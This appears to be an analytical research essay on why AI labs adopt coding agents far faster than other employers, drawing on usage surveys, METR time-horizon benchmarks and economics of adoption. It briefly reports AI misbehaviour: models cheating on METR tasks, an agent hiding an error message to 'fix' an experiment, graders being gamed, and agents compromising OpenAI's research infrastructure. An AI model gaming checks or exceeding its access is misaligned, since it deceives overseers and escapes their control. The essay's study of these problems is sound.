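OpenAI's customers also differ widely in how much they use its models. Each month the company ranks its enterprise customers by output tokens per active user and compares the top 10% with the middle 10%. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, published in August 2026, reports that the top group generated 8.3 times as many tokens per user as the middle group in June, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI calls the top group "frontier firms", though the term doesn't mean that they train frontier models.

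Some of the ratio results from OpenAI's method, because it selects the top group by the same measure it then uses to compare the groups, and different companies may qualify each month. But that doesn't explain why the ratio tripled in five months. An earlier edition of the series, which measured use per worker, put the gap at 3.5 times, up from 2 times in April 2025. OpenAI found that only 36% of that gap came from sending more messages, and the rest came from getting more out of each message.

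OpenAI reports that typical firms use AI about the same amount whatever their industry, which is another reason to doubt that the mix of jobs explains heavy use. If it did, typical technology companies should be well ahead of typical manufacturers. Industries differ more among the heaviest users. In information and technology, these firms use AI 11.7 times as much as typical firms in the same industry, compared with 5.3 times in manufacturing. So having a lot of programmers doesn't seem to be enough to make a company a heavy user, but it may help a company that is determined to become one.

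The heaviest users among OpenAI's enterprise customers are far behind OpenAI itself on the two measures it publishes for both. In a given week, 21% of active users at top-decile firms use plugins, which connect an agent to a company's own data and tools, compared with 9% at typical firms and 95% at OpenAI. For skills, the figures are 19% at top-decile firms, 3% at typical firms and 96% among Codex users at OpenAI. But plugins and skills are OpenAI's own features, so a company could use agents very heavily without them. A tenth of OpenAI's enterprise customers is also a broad group, so the average would obscure a start-up that relies heavily on agents.

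None of this shows that the top firms get more done. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*, pointed out that the report doesn't cover return on investment. OpenAI calls tokens an imperfect measure of business value.

### The rest of the economy

Official statistics cover the employers that OpenAI's data miss, but they measure a much weaker kind of use. The main American source is a survey in which the Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI recently. In early May 2026, 19.8% said they had, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software publishers, and about 14% in retail. By July the national figure was 21.7%, up from 17.7% in January, according to an analysis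 of the same survey reported in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME’s 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*.

The survey measures the share of businesses that use AI, not the share of workers, and it counts a café with three employees and a bank with 100,000 as one business each. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, used a longer version of the survey from the winter of 2025–26 and found that 18% of firms used AI, but that the share rose to 32% when they weighted each firm by its number of employees. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, it was 50% to 60%. Most firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions, and two thirds used it only to help with tasks, not to take any over. Only about 10% of the businesses surveyed responded, but that was still 117,000 businesses.

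Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". Since then it has asked about AI used in any business function, so an increase in reported use across that date could come from the new question.

Other surveys have found much higher figures. A survey of about 6,000 executives in four countries found that 69% of firms overall and 78% of those in the United States used AI, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). The executives themselves averaged 1.5 hours a week with it, and 28% never used it. A Goldman Sachs survey found 86%, but it covered small-business owners who had been through the bank's own training programme. Only 15% of those owners said AI was fully integrated into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

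A national survey described in Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, up from 33% in August 2024. The share was around 80% for computer programmers and 87.3% for computer and information research scientists, the official category closest to AI researchers. This measure counts any use at work, so even a lab where everyone used AI would be only about 20 points ahead of programmers in general. Nearly all of the labs' lead over other programmers is in how they use AI rather than whether they use it.

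The survey also found that fewer than 3% of tasks were done with AI by more than half of the people who did them.

None of these surveys measures the use of agents. The closest is a poll of small-business workers, half of whom used AI. Of those users, 6% said they used it to automate workflows with minimal human involvement, according to MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*. That is about 3% of all the workers polled. A second rough estimate, about 8%, comes from taking the 45% of workers who use generative AI and assuming they use agents as often as OpenAI's organisational customers use Codex. The first figure leaves out larger companies, and the second leaves out Claude Code and every other rival, so the true share in mid-2026 could have been somewhat higher than either, though still far below OpenAI's 98%.

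### Whether the lead is closing

Use outside the labs is growing fast. Codex passed 5 million weekly users in June 2026, more than six times the number in February, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone*. The average outside engineer's Codex share grew fivefold in the first half of the year. Between February and the summer, the number of lawyers using Codex each week at enterprise customers grew 108-fold, though from almost nothing, and the number of engineers grew fivefold.

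Some of that growth is in the use of Codex, not in the use of agents overall. An engineer who switches from Claude Code to Codex adds one to OpenAI's count without using agents any more than before. Because the count leaves out other companies' agents, it understates outside use of agents and overstates how fast that use is growing.

OpenAI's lead over outside organisations in the share of staff using Codex grew from about 40 percentage points in August 2025 to about 80 in June 2026. That lead can hardly get bigger, because 98% of OpenAI's staff already use Codex, so outside organisations will catch up on this measure sooner or later.

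The labs' lead in how much people use agents has no such ceiling, and it seems to have been growing. Inside OpenAI, the median worker's output of tokens rose at least tenfold in every job function between November 2025 and June 2026, and 27-fold in engineering. OpenAI reports that use at typical firms grew roughly two- to threefold over a year, which is strong evidence that they were falling further behind. Between January and June, use per person at the top-decile firms roughly tripled relative to typical firms, so it can't have grown much more than ninefold, even if all of the typical firms' growth came after January. That is less than the growth inside OpenAI, but the periods differ by two months and a median worker's use isn't the same as a firm's average, so the comparison doesn't prove much about the heaviest outside users.

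The heaviest individual users show the same pattern. At OpenAI, daily agent running time for users at the 99th percentile grew by nearly 88% between early April and June. Johnston and colleagues report growth of about 25% at the same percentile among organisational users.

All of this evidence stops in the summer of 2026. Since then, OpenAI has launched GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work, an agent for people who don't program, both on 9 July. Its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter, according to Exame. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% that quarter, after more than doubling the quarter before. OpenAI was also cutting its prices aggressively, so its customers' use of AI probably grew faster than their spending. The share of people outside the labs who use agents must now be well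 above 17%. It is harder to guess whether a typical customer has started to catch up with OpenAI in depth of use, because the extra revenue could come from the same top 10% of firms moving further ahead of the rest.

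## Whether models master research engineering before other work

OpenAI's engineers relied on agents months before its lawyers did, and engineers at its customers are still far ahead of lawyers there. Perhaps the models simply got good at engineering first. The usual argument for expecting this runs as follows:

1. Reinforcement learning, the training method behind much of the recent progress in coding, works best where a computer can check the result.
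2. A computer can check much of what research engineers do.
3. Labs choose what to train their models for, and they want this skill.
4. So models become good at research engineering before they become good at most other work.

This argument is mostly right, but it overstates how much of a research engineer's job a computer can check. It also applies to programmers everywhere, so it is more useful for predicting which professions will adopt agents early than which employers will.

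### Learning from a score

A language model is first trained to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. A program feeds it enormous amounts of writing and code and adjusts the model's internal numbers whenever it predicts the next fragment badly. This teaches the model a lot about what code looks like but gives it no practice at completing tasks.

Models practice through reinforcement learning. Suppose the job is to fix a bug. The model tries 100 times, a program runs the project's tests on every attempt, and 12 attempts pass. Training then makes the model more likely to do what it did in those 12. After many thousands of bugs, the model is better at fixing bugs it has never seen, and nobody has had to read any of the attempts.

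If a model makes 100 attempts at a legal opinion, an experienced lawyer has to read them all, and a second lawyer may disagree about which were good. A choice of research direction is even harder to grade, because a year may pass before anyone knows whether it was right. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives this difficulty of grading as the reason reinforcement learning has helped most with coding and mathematics. Labs can have people or other models grade other work, but then the training rewards whatever impresses the grader.

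Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of model ability grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. Around that time, labs began to focus on reinforcement learning and on "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But other things changed over the same years, so the timing is weak evidence about the cause.

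People who believed the argument also got the dates wrong at first. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had thought there were fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, especially on easily verified programming. In August, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reported that labs had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning without very large jumps in performance. The jumps on easily verified programming came about six months later.

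### What a computer can check in AI research

Research engineers produce several things that a program can score. Code either passes its tests or fails them. Training runs can be timed, and a faster one is better if the resulting model is just as good. Training also produces a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, so a new method that lowers the loss with the same amount of compute is an improvement.

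Anthropic runs a test with this kind of score on every model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

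Anthropic points out that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so this result doesn't mean that Claude can make the company's real training 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more useful, because they all started from the same code. It shows very fast improvement at a task that resembles part of a research engineer's job.

Agents did much worse on code that had already been heavily optimised. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the least time. METR (2026) counted 77 successive records by 36 contributors, who cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. METR then gave six AI models the optimised code and up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5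 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress.

METR's rough estimate is that human contributors spend about $2,500 worth of time on each 1% gain, so $10,000 of human labour would have bought about 4%. The speedrun is as easy to score as Anthropic's test. The difference is that the contestants had already used up the obvious improvements, and what remained required new ideas. (METR published this in July, and the models released since then may well do better.)

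The least controversial part of the argument is that labs want their models to be good at research engineering. They sell coding agents, so they would train models to program even if their own researchers didn't use such agents.

### How long a task models can finish

METR's time horizons, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, are the best-known measure of progress on checkable engineering. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks in its suite and records how long the successful attempts take. An agent then tries each task six times, and a program scores the results. Agents generally succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time, called its 50% time horizon. The agent usually finishes several times faster than the person did.

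Lee (2026) recounts in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of 4 minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 about 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026. Mythos Preview later reached 16 hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, a rate that multiplies it by about 17 in a year.

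The recent numbers are much less precise than they look. METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving little evidence of where its limit was. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours on that suite unreliable. Models also sometimes cheat. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that when METR reviewed apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

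A model with a 12-hour horizon also doesn't reliably finish 12 hours of work. METR's horizon at an 80% success rate was only about an hour and a half for the best public models of early 2026.

Equal multiples on the chart aren't equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the growth between GPT-4 and o1 fell within that easier range, so the growth since o1 is more impressive than the same multiple would have been before it.

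None of this shows that models master engineering before other work, because METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score all of them. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace human workers. By METR's own account, which Witkin cites, its tasks differ from real ones in that they involve no other people or agents, rarely require economising on a scarce resource, and seldom punish mistakes. Witkin goes too far, because a fixed set of tasks can still show that newer models are better at that kind of task, but comparing engineering with other work would require tasks from other work too.

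METR has made two such comparisons. In July 2025 it looked at nine benchmarks covering areas such as mathematics, robotics and self-driving. According to METR's *研究*, a Chinese-language list of its studies, horizons in these areas were growing at rates similar to those in software. Horizons were longer in some fields than in others, but software wasn't obviously improving faster than the rest. But benchmarks in any field tend to test things that are easy to score, so this comparison probably missed the work that is hardest for models.

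The second comparison is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026 with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The models continued to improve exponentially on the checkable tasks but were weaker on tasks that needed judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, which is a normal part of its researchers' work, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

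Models seem to be mastering the checkable parts of the research engineer's job well before the rest of it. Models that could finish a day or more of programming failed completely at designing an evaluation, which is also part of AI research. That result comes from only two tasks, though, and METR's staff may have high standards for what counts as a useful test.

### Easy and cheap to verify

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from spring 2026, Greenblatt estimated models' 50% horizon on software engineering (SWE) tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy and cheap to check. He put it at about 20 times the horizon on METR's suite, having previously expected about 4 times. He thought the horizon on tasks picked at random from inside AI companies was only a third to a half as long as on METR's suite.

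| Kind of task | Approximate 50% time horizon, early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Easy and cheap to verify, few new ideas needed | A month to several years |
| METR's task suite | About 12 hours |
| Random tasks inside AI companies | About 4 to 6 hours |

The top row is Greenblatt's estimate for public models with a budget similar to the cost of a person. The bottom row is METR's 12 hours divided by his figure of two or three. All of this is one researcher's judgement, though it is based partly on his own long experiments.

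Greenblatt thinks checkability helps an agent during training, as the usual argument holds, and also while it is working. An agent that can write a set of tests and run them with little effort can keep going for days, because when it makes a stupid mistake, a test fails and it tries something else. Greenblatt distinguishes tasks like this from tasks that trainers can check but the agent can't easily check for itself. He thinks the gap between these two kinds is much larger than the gap between the second kind and tasks that nobody can easily check. If so, the usual argument overstates the importance of training and understates the importance of the agent's ability to test its own work.

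Greenblatt's experiments show how much this can achieve. He had agents work on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of labour. He spent an hour or two writing instructions and got what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. The code was poor and the agents often tried to stop too early, but they could recover from bad decisions by continuing to test and repair their work.

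He also gave the agents an AI research task that was easy to verify but started from something people had already optimised. They made between a few days' and just over a week's progress. As with the NanoGPT speedrun, having a good score to aim at wasn't enough. The agents were bad at finding ideas and at deciding which ones deserved time, so they mostly tinkered.

Greenblatt concludes that not much current AI research is straightforwardly easy to check and also requires few ideas. Work that meets both conditions includes writing a fast version of an experiment from an exact specification, building simple internal tools, and testing different prompts against a good benchmark. Building practice tasks for reinforcement learning may not meet them, because it is hard to tell whether a task is good.

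Full-scale training is the clearest exception. An agent can time a small program thousands of times in an afternoon, but it can't repeat a training run that occupies much of a lab's computing power for weeks. Testing on a small model is not always enough, because a change that works there may fail on a large one. Much of the engineering that only labs do is therefore harder to check than ordinary software such as an accounting program, whose maker can usually rerun all its tests for a few dollars.

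### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's test of Claude's suggestions against its researchers' detours also measures progress in the models' research judgement. At each of 129 points where a researcher took a detour, the models saw only the work so far, while the Claude judge also saw how the session ended. The judge rated the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, above the researcher's choice 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

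The rise of 13 points in about five months is the best evidence that research judgement is improving too. Progress was slower than on the optimisation test, though the scales are so different that the comparison isn't very informative. A win is also weaker evidence here than in a test of code, because the judge knew that the researcher's choice had led to a detour, but nobody tried the model's suggestion to see whether it would have led to a worse one.

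Models won only about 20% of the time where the researcher had chosen well, so the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. If every research decision were either a detour or a good choice of this kind, the researchers would have to go wrong about two thirds of the time for Claude to match them overall.

Greenblatt, writing at about the time of these sessions, thought that taste and judgement were improving substantially more slowly than agents' general abilities. One explanation he considers is that judgement learned in one field doesn't transfer well to others. If so, judgement in fields where labs don't use much reinforcement learning would improve mainly through pretraining, where he thinks progress is perhaps two to three times slower than AI progress overall.

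Anthropic responds that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and rarely from flashes of brilliance. Greenblatt partly agrees, since he thinks much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research. A model with mediocre judgement could therefore still do much of the work, although someone has to decide which experiments are worth the computing power.

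### Ordinary work at OpenAI and Google

If checkability decided everything, agents at the labs should do best on code and worst on tasks like writing and analysis. OpenAI published success rates in November for tasks that its agents completed on their own, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds some of the broader categories:

| Work at OpenAI | Estimated success rate |
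|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that serves finished models to users | 25% |

This is nearly the opposite of what the simple argument predicts. Agents did better at communication and analysis, which are hard to score automatically, than at infrastructure code. They succeeded in launching a training run about a third of the time, even though it is easy to check whether a run starts and keeps going.

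Some of this may come from how OpenAI measured success. The tasks may differ in length, since summarizing something for colleagues is probably a smaller job than changing the code that serves a model to millions of people. Hard-to-check work may also get overly generous marks, because a poor summary can look fine to a reviewer while broken code visibly fails. Even so, a lab's real code is evidently much harder for agents than the self-contained programs in a benchmark.

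The agents are improving quickly on this real work. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. But a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours. That spring, METR had judged that the labs' best internal models had a horizon of 16 hours or more on its own suite. The gap is therefore at least fivefold, wider than Greenblatt's twofold or threefold gap.

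The gap is even wider at higher reliability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark are 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure and 41 times higher than the Google one.

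Naam concludes from this that forecasts based on the benchmark are badly wrong. But the gap exists partly because METR's human testers come to each task without knowing the project, and someone who works on it every day might be up to ten times faster. A job that takes an OpenAI engineer 16 minutes could take one of METR's testers more than two hours. That would explain most of the gap but still leave real tasks three or four times harder than the benchmark suggests. So models did become good at checkable engineering tasks early, but most of a research engineer's real tasks are messier.

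### Programmers everywhere

Mathematics is easier to check than AI research. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, and they don't need to run an experiment to check it. If checkability matters as much as the argument claims, AI should do very well in mathematics, and it does. In November 2026 Claude and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports.

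AI has settled one of the most famous problems in mathematics, while OpenAI's agents still fail in most attempts to launch a training run. This supports the idea that models master checkable work first, but counts against the idea that they master research engineering before all other work.

Ordinary software is also at least as easy to check as AI research. Any company with a good set of tests can let an agent work until the tests pass, and Greenblatt's most impressive results came from software projects, not AI research. An agent that becomes good at debugging a lab's training code will presumably also be good at debugging a bank's payment system, once the bank can buy the agent.

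Model ability therefore explains which professions adopt agents first much better than it explains which employers do. It fits OpenAI's engineers taking up agents before its lawyers. It can't explain why OpenAI's engineers relied on Codex so much more than its customers' engineers did, because both groups could use much the same models for similar work. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI's lawyers used agents far more than outside engineers did.

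Labs could still gain an advantage by training models on their own work. A lab can turn its old bugs, crashed training runs and finished experiments into practice tasks with known answers. Few other employers could do the same with a model they rent. A model trained this way should be unusually good at its maker's code, but OpenAI's agents succeed only a quarter of the time on tasks involving the code that serves its models, so any such advantage is still limited.

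## Why agents are easier to adopt inside a lab

Free tokens may partly explain why OpenAI's lawyers use agents more than outside engineers do, but a lab also has much less to do before an agent can start work.

### One agent, two employers

Suppose that an AI lab and a mid-sized insurer both want the same agent for part of their core work. At the lab it will find out why experiments crash. At the insurer it will read claims for water damage, check them against the policy and propose a payment. To leave model ability out of it, assume that the agent is equally good at both jobs. The insurer is imaginary, but many companies would recognise its to-do list:

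| Step | The insurer | The lab | For the lab, the step is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Compares suppliers, negotiates terms and finds a budget | Already owns the agent | Skipped |
| Access to data | Has to let an outside company's system read customers' bank details and sometimes medical records | Keeps its code, logs and results in-house | Shortened |
| Security approval | Checks what the agent can read, change and send out | Does the same, for an agent that can run code on valuable systems | Still there |
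| Integration | Connects the agent to scanned letters and a claims system that may be decades old | Already runs its experiments through code | Shortened |
| Staff training | Teaches claims handlers what to delegate and how to spot errors | Employs people who build such agents | Shortened |
| Redesign of work | Decides who approves payments and who handles odd cases | Decides who reviews code and who picks experiments | Still there |
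| Liability for errors | Risks complaints, lawsuits and a regulator's attention | Mostly wastes its own time and computing power | Shortened |

Liability slows several of the other steps because it determines how reliable the agent has to be. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, distinguishes two kinds of 70% accuracy. The agent may get the same 70% of tasks right every time, in which case the insurer can give it those tasks and keep the rest. Or it may fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, so somebody has to check every claim. Narayanan's team found that accuracy rose sharply across roughly two years of models, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

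A lab can tolerate an unreliable agent more easily than many other businesses can. If the agent reports that it has fixed a crashed experiment, the researcher can check by running the experiment again. But an insurer whose agent wrongly refuses a claim may not find out until the customer complains.

Security is the step where a lab may be worse off than other companies. In July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. An insurer's claims agent could do serious harm by leaking customers' data, but it wouldn't normally have access to comparable infrastructure.

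The best evidence on integration comes from factories. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a compulsory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 manufacturing establishments. Only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021. Plants with cloud computing were more likely to use it, while having older computer systems on site didn't make much difference. The reasons managers gave most often for not using AI were cost and the lack of a suitable use, followed by a lack of expertise. More productive plants were no likelier to use AI than others, which McElheran and colleagues take as a sign that organisations' lack of readiness is also a key barrier. The survey predates useful commercial agents, but an insurer with a 30-year-old claims system has much the same problem integrating them.

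Insurers seem to be moving slowly. State Farm, a major American insurer, said in February 2026 that it was taking part in Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses. TechInformed describes the insurer's plans as early-stage and within regulatory guardrails.

The lab still has to redesign its work. In *Building OpenAI with OpenAI*, Lionetti (2025), then OpenAI's chief commercial officer, wrote that the company faces "the questions every customer asks", such as where to start and how to fit new tools into existing ways of working. Lionetti had a reason to sound sympathetic to customers, but also wrote that OpenAI's teams make such changes in weeks instead of quarters. By OpenAI's own account, then, it has the same problem as its customers but works through it faster.

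### Why adoption looks like a loss at first

Most of the insurer's work in that table produces nothing it can sell. Economists call this complementary investment, meaning the new procedures, training and software that make a technology useful. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) shows how this investment affects productivity figures when a general-purpose technology arrives. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, spreads through the whole economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions.

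Economists usually measure productivity growth as whatever output growth remains after they subtract the contributions of capital and labour:

productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share of output × capital growth) − (labour's share of output × labour growth)

Suppose the insurer has 100 claims staff, who settle 100,000 claims a year. It moves ten of them to the agent project for a year. They write down rules that existed only in people's heads, connect the agent to the claims system and test the results, while the other 90 settle 90,000 claims. The insurer uses the same amount of labour but settles 10% fewer claims, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. But the ten have built a valuable new way of handling claims, which the formula doesn't count as output.

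The next year all 100 go back to claims, and with the agent's help they settle 120,000. Measured productivity rises by a third, which this time is too high. The formula also leaves the new process out of capital, so the extra claims appear to have required no investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, which gives the J-curve its shape.

The hidden investment can be very large. In the 2021 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson adjusted for the unmeasured investment that went with computer hardware and software, and estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level.

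Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the dip is largely a measurement problem. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found real losses as well. It compared American manufacturers' use of AI in 2017 and 2021 with records of their performance. A plant whose AI use was one standard deviation higher had 1.33% lower productivity, all else equal. Unfinished goods piled up and plants shed workers. A method meant to isolate cause and effect put the loss at about 44%, but that estimate applies to businesses that were only just able to adopt AI, and McElheran and colleagues don't think it holds for digitally advanced ones.

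Older plants lost the most productivity, about half of it because they abandoned management practices that had worked before. Early adopters that survived the dip grew faster afterwards. Among younger plants, the same difference in AI use was associated with roughly 2% higher growth in output per worker over the four years.

Labs look much more like the young plants. OpenAI dates from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021, so neither had decades of procedure to disrupt. They presumably still go through some of the dip, since an engineer who spends a week writing tests and instructions for agents isn't training a model that week. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues that software development as a whole is now at the bottom of the J-curve, because programmers have the tools but haven't yet learned to specify and verify work in the way the tools require. That would include much of what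 labs do.

The study closest to the insurer's business, *The Innovation Tax* (2026), is less convincing. It reports a J-curve at American banks, whose return on assets relative to a comparison group went from about −0.10% in the quarter before they adopted generative AI to +0.30% in the quarter they did. But it dates adoption from the first time a bank mentioned generative AI in its filings to the financial regulator. Banks are unlikely to have redesigned their work and profited from it within a single quarter. They may just prefer to tell investors about AI when business is going well.

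### The last mile

A general model comes without knowledge of the insurer's policies or of how its staff handle a claim for a burst pipe in an empty house. Someone has to supply that knowledge, and the cost can decide whether the agent is worth having. *The last mile problem in AI*, from the Washington research institute Brookings, estimates such costs for computer vision (AI that interprets images). About 80% of the visual tasks it considers could technically be automated, but only 23%, weighted by pay, were also worth automating.

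Its example is a bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year. They spend about 6% of their time checking the quality of ingredients, so a perfect system would save roughly $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost to build. An industrial bakery could spread the same cost over many more bakers. The size at which the system costs the same as the workers is its minimum viable scale, and most firms are below it. Even a company with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work.

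Like the industrial bakery, a lab can save enough to afford a lot of customisation. To take invented numbers, if 500 researchers cost $500,000 a year each and spend 6% of their time on crashed experiments, the lab could save up to $15 million a year. It also needs less customisation, because coding agents already come with the tools that programmers use, and a researcher who finds one missing can write it.

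The 23% figure is probably too low for agents. Customising a vision system usually means training it on labelled pictures, while an agent can start from written instructions. The insurer would still have to test the agent on old claims and connect it to its systems, but it might spend far less than the vision estimates suggest. A supplier could also build an insurance agent once and sell it to the whole industry. Brookings estimates that if suppliers did this for vision at competitive prices, automation would make financial sense for as much as 88% of the work, measured by pay.

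So far, labs have sent people to help customers adopt AI. In an Epoch AI study, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) counted the jobs that the leading labs were advertising in early March. Technical roles of this kind had grown in a year from 5% to 11% of Anthropic's openings and from 11% to 17% of OpenAI's. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, so OpenAI was advertising more than twice as many of these customer roles as research jobs.

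Some of these roles are for "forward deployed engineers", who work with a customer to fit AI into its business. According to AI as Normal Technology, OpenAI's engineers have worked with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised advice about pesticides.

Denain and Hutcheson conclude that customers are struggling to make full use of the products. The growth in adoption roles is rather weak evidence of that. Sales-related openings at OpenAI grew from 18% to 28% of the total, and adoption roles were about three fifths of them in both years, so OpenAI may just have been selling more. Job listings also don't show how many people were hired, since one listing can lead to ten hires or none. The share of openings that were for adoption roles is more persuasive than its growth, because OpenAI would be unlikely to use a sixth of its openings to help customers with something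 they could easily set up themselves.

### How fast organisations change

In AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that AI will spread slowly however good it gets. They divide the process into four stages: researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, people start using the products, and finally organisations and laws change to take advantage of them. They expect the last stage to take decades.

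The main precedent cited for slow adoption is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove the machines through gears and belts. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric one, which didn't help much. The gains came after they realised they could take power wherever they wanted and rearranged the whole factory around the assembly line. That took 40 years and needed new ways of training and hiring workers.

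On this view, the insurer could have a perfect model and still be unable to adopt it, because improving the model doesn't settle who is responsible for a refused claim. People also don't always use the models they have access to. AI as Normal Technology reported in 2025 that almost a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the barriers, but adoption may take less time than the decades they expect. An agent can read the insurer's old code and write much of the software needed to connect it to the claims system, whereas an electric motor couldn't help anyone redesign a factory. That would make integration much faster but would hardly reduce delays over liability. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this puts AI in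 the same class as earlier technologies.

In the July 2026 talk, Narayanan said that the last stage had not really started even in software engineering. If so, labs are ahead in using agents but have barely begun to reorganise around them. There are some signs of reorganisation, though. One OpenAI team no longer holds office hours for broken experiments, and Fast Company Middle East's *Anthropic's office is surprisingly AI-first, even for an AI company* describes a company reorganising itself around Claude, with employees relying on it for most of their daily work. These changes are small compared with rebuilding a factory, but they took months.

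### Being the first customer

*How AI giants are putting their own bots to work*, Business Report's summary of a Wall Street Journal article, describes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as "customer zero" for their own tools. The companies try the tools on their own staff and fix the weaknesses they find before selling to anyone else.

If an agent "fixes" a crashed experiment by hiding the error message, a researcher at the lab can send the whole session to the people who build the agent. They might change its instructions that afternoon, and the people who train the next model can add similar cases to its training. A claims handler at an insurer who catches an agent misreading an exclusion for frozen pipes can improve the insurer's own instructions and report the problem to the supplier. But the supplier has many other customers, and privacy rules may stop it from looking at the claim.

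The lab can also catch faults before a model is finished. Cloud Native Now's *How Anthropic Dogfoods On Claude Code* reports that Anthropic's staff use Claude Code with the latest research versions of the model, which lets them notice changes in its behaviour during development. Anthropic didn't have this kind of feedback in earlier launches.

The same thing happens outside research. Lionetti describes a customer support agent at OpenAI for which every conversation becomes training data and support staff work on improving the system as well as answering queries. Insurers have support staff too, so this example is closer to their situation than any involving training runs. However, the post gives no figures for how much the agent improved, and it was written to interest customers in OpenAI's products.

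Customers get some of the benefit, because they never see the faults that the lab fixes before launch. But lab staff mostly find the faults that show up in their own work. Nobody at Anthropic spends the day reading insurance claims, so a model can seem polished to its makers and still work badly for an insurer. Being the first customer therefore probably increases the lab's lead in adopting agents more over insurers than over other programmers.

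### Software companies and agent start-ups

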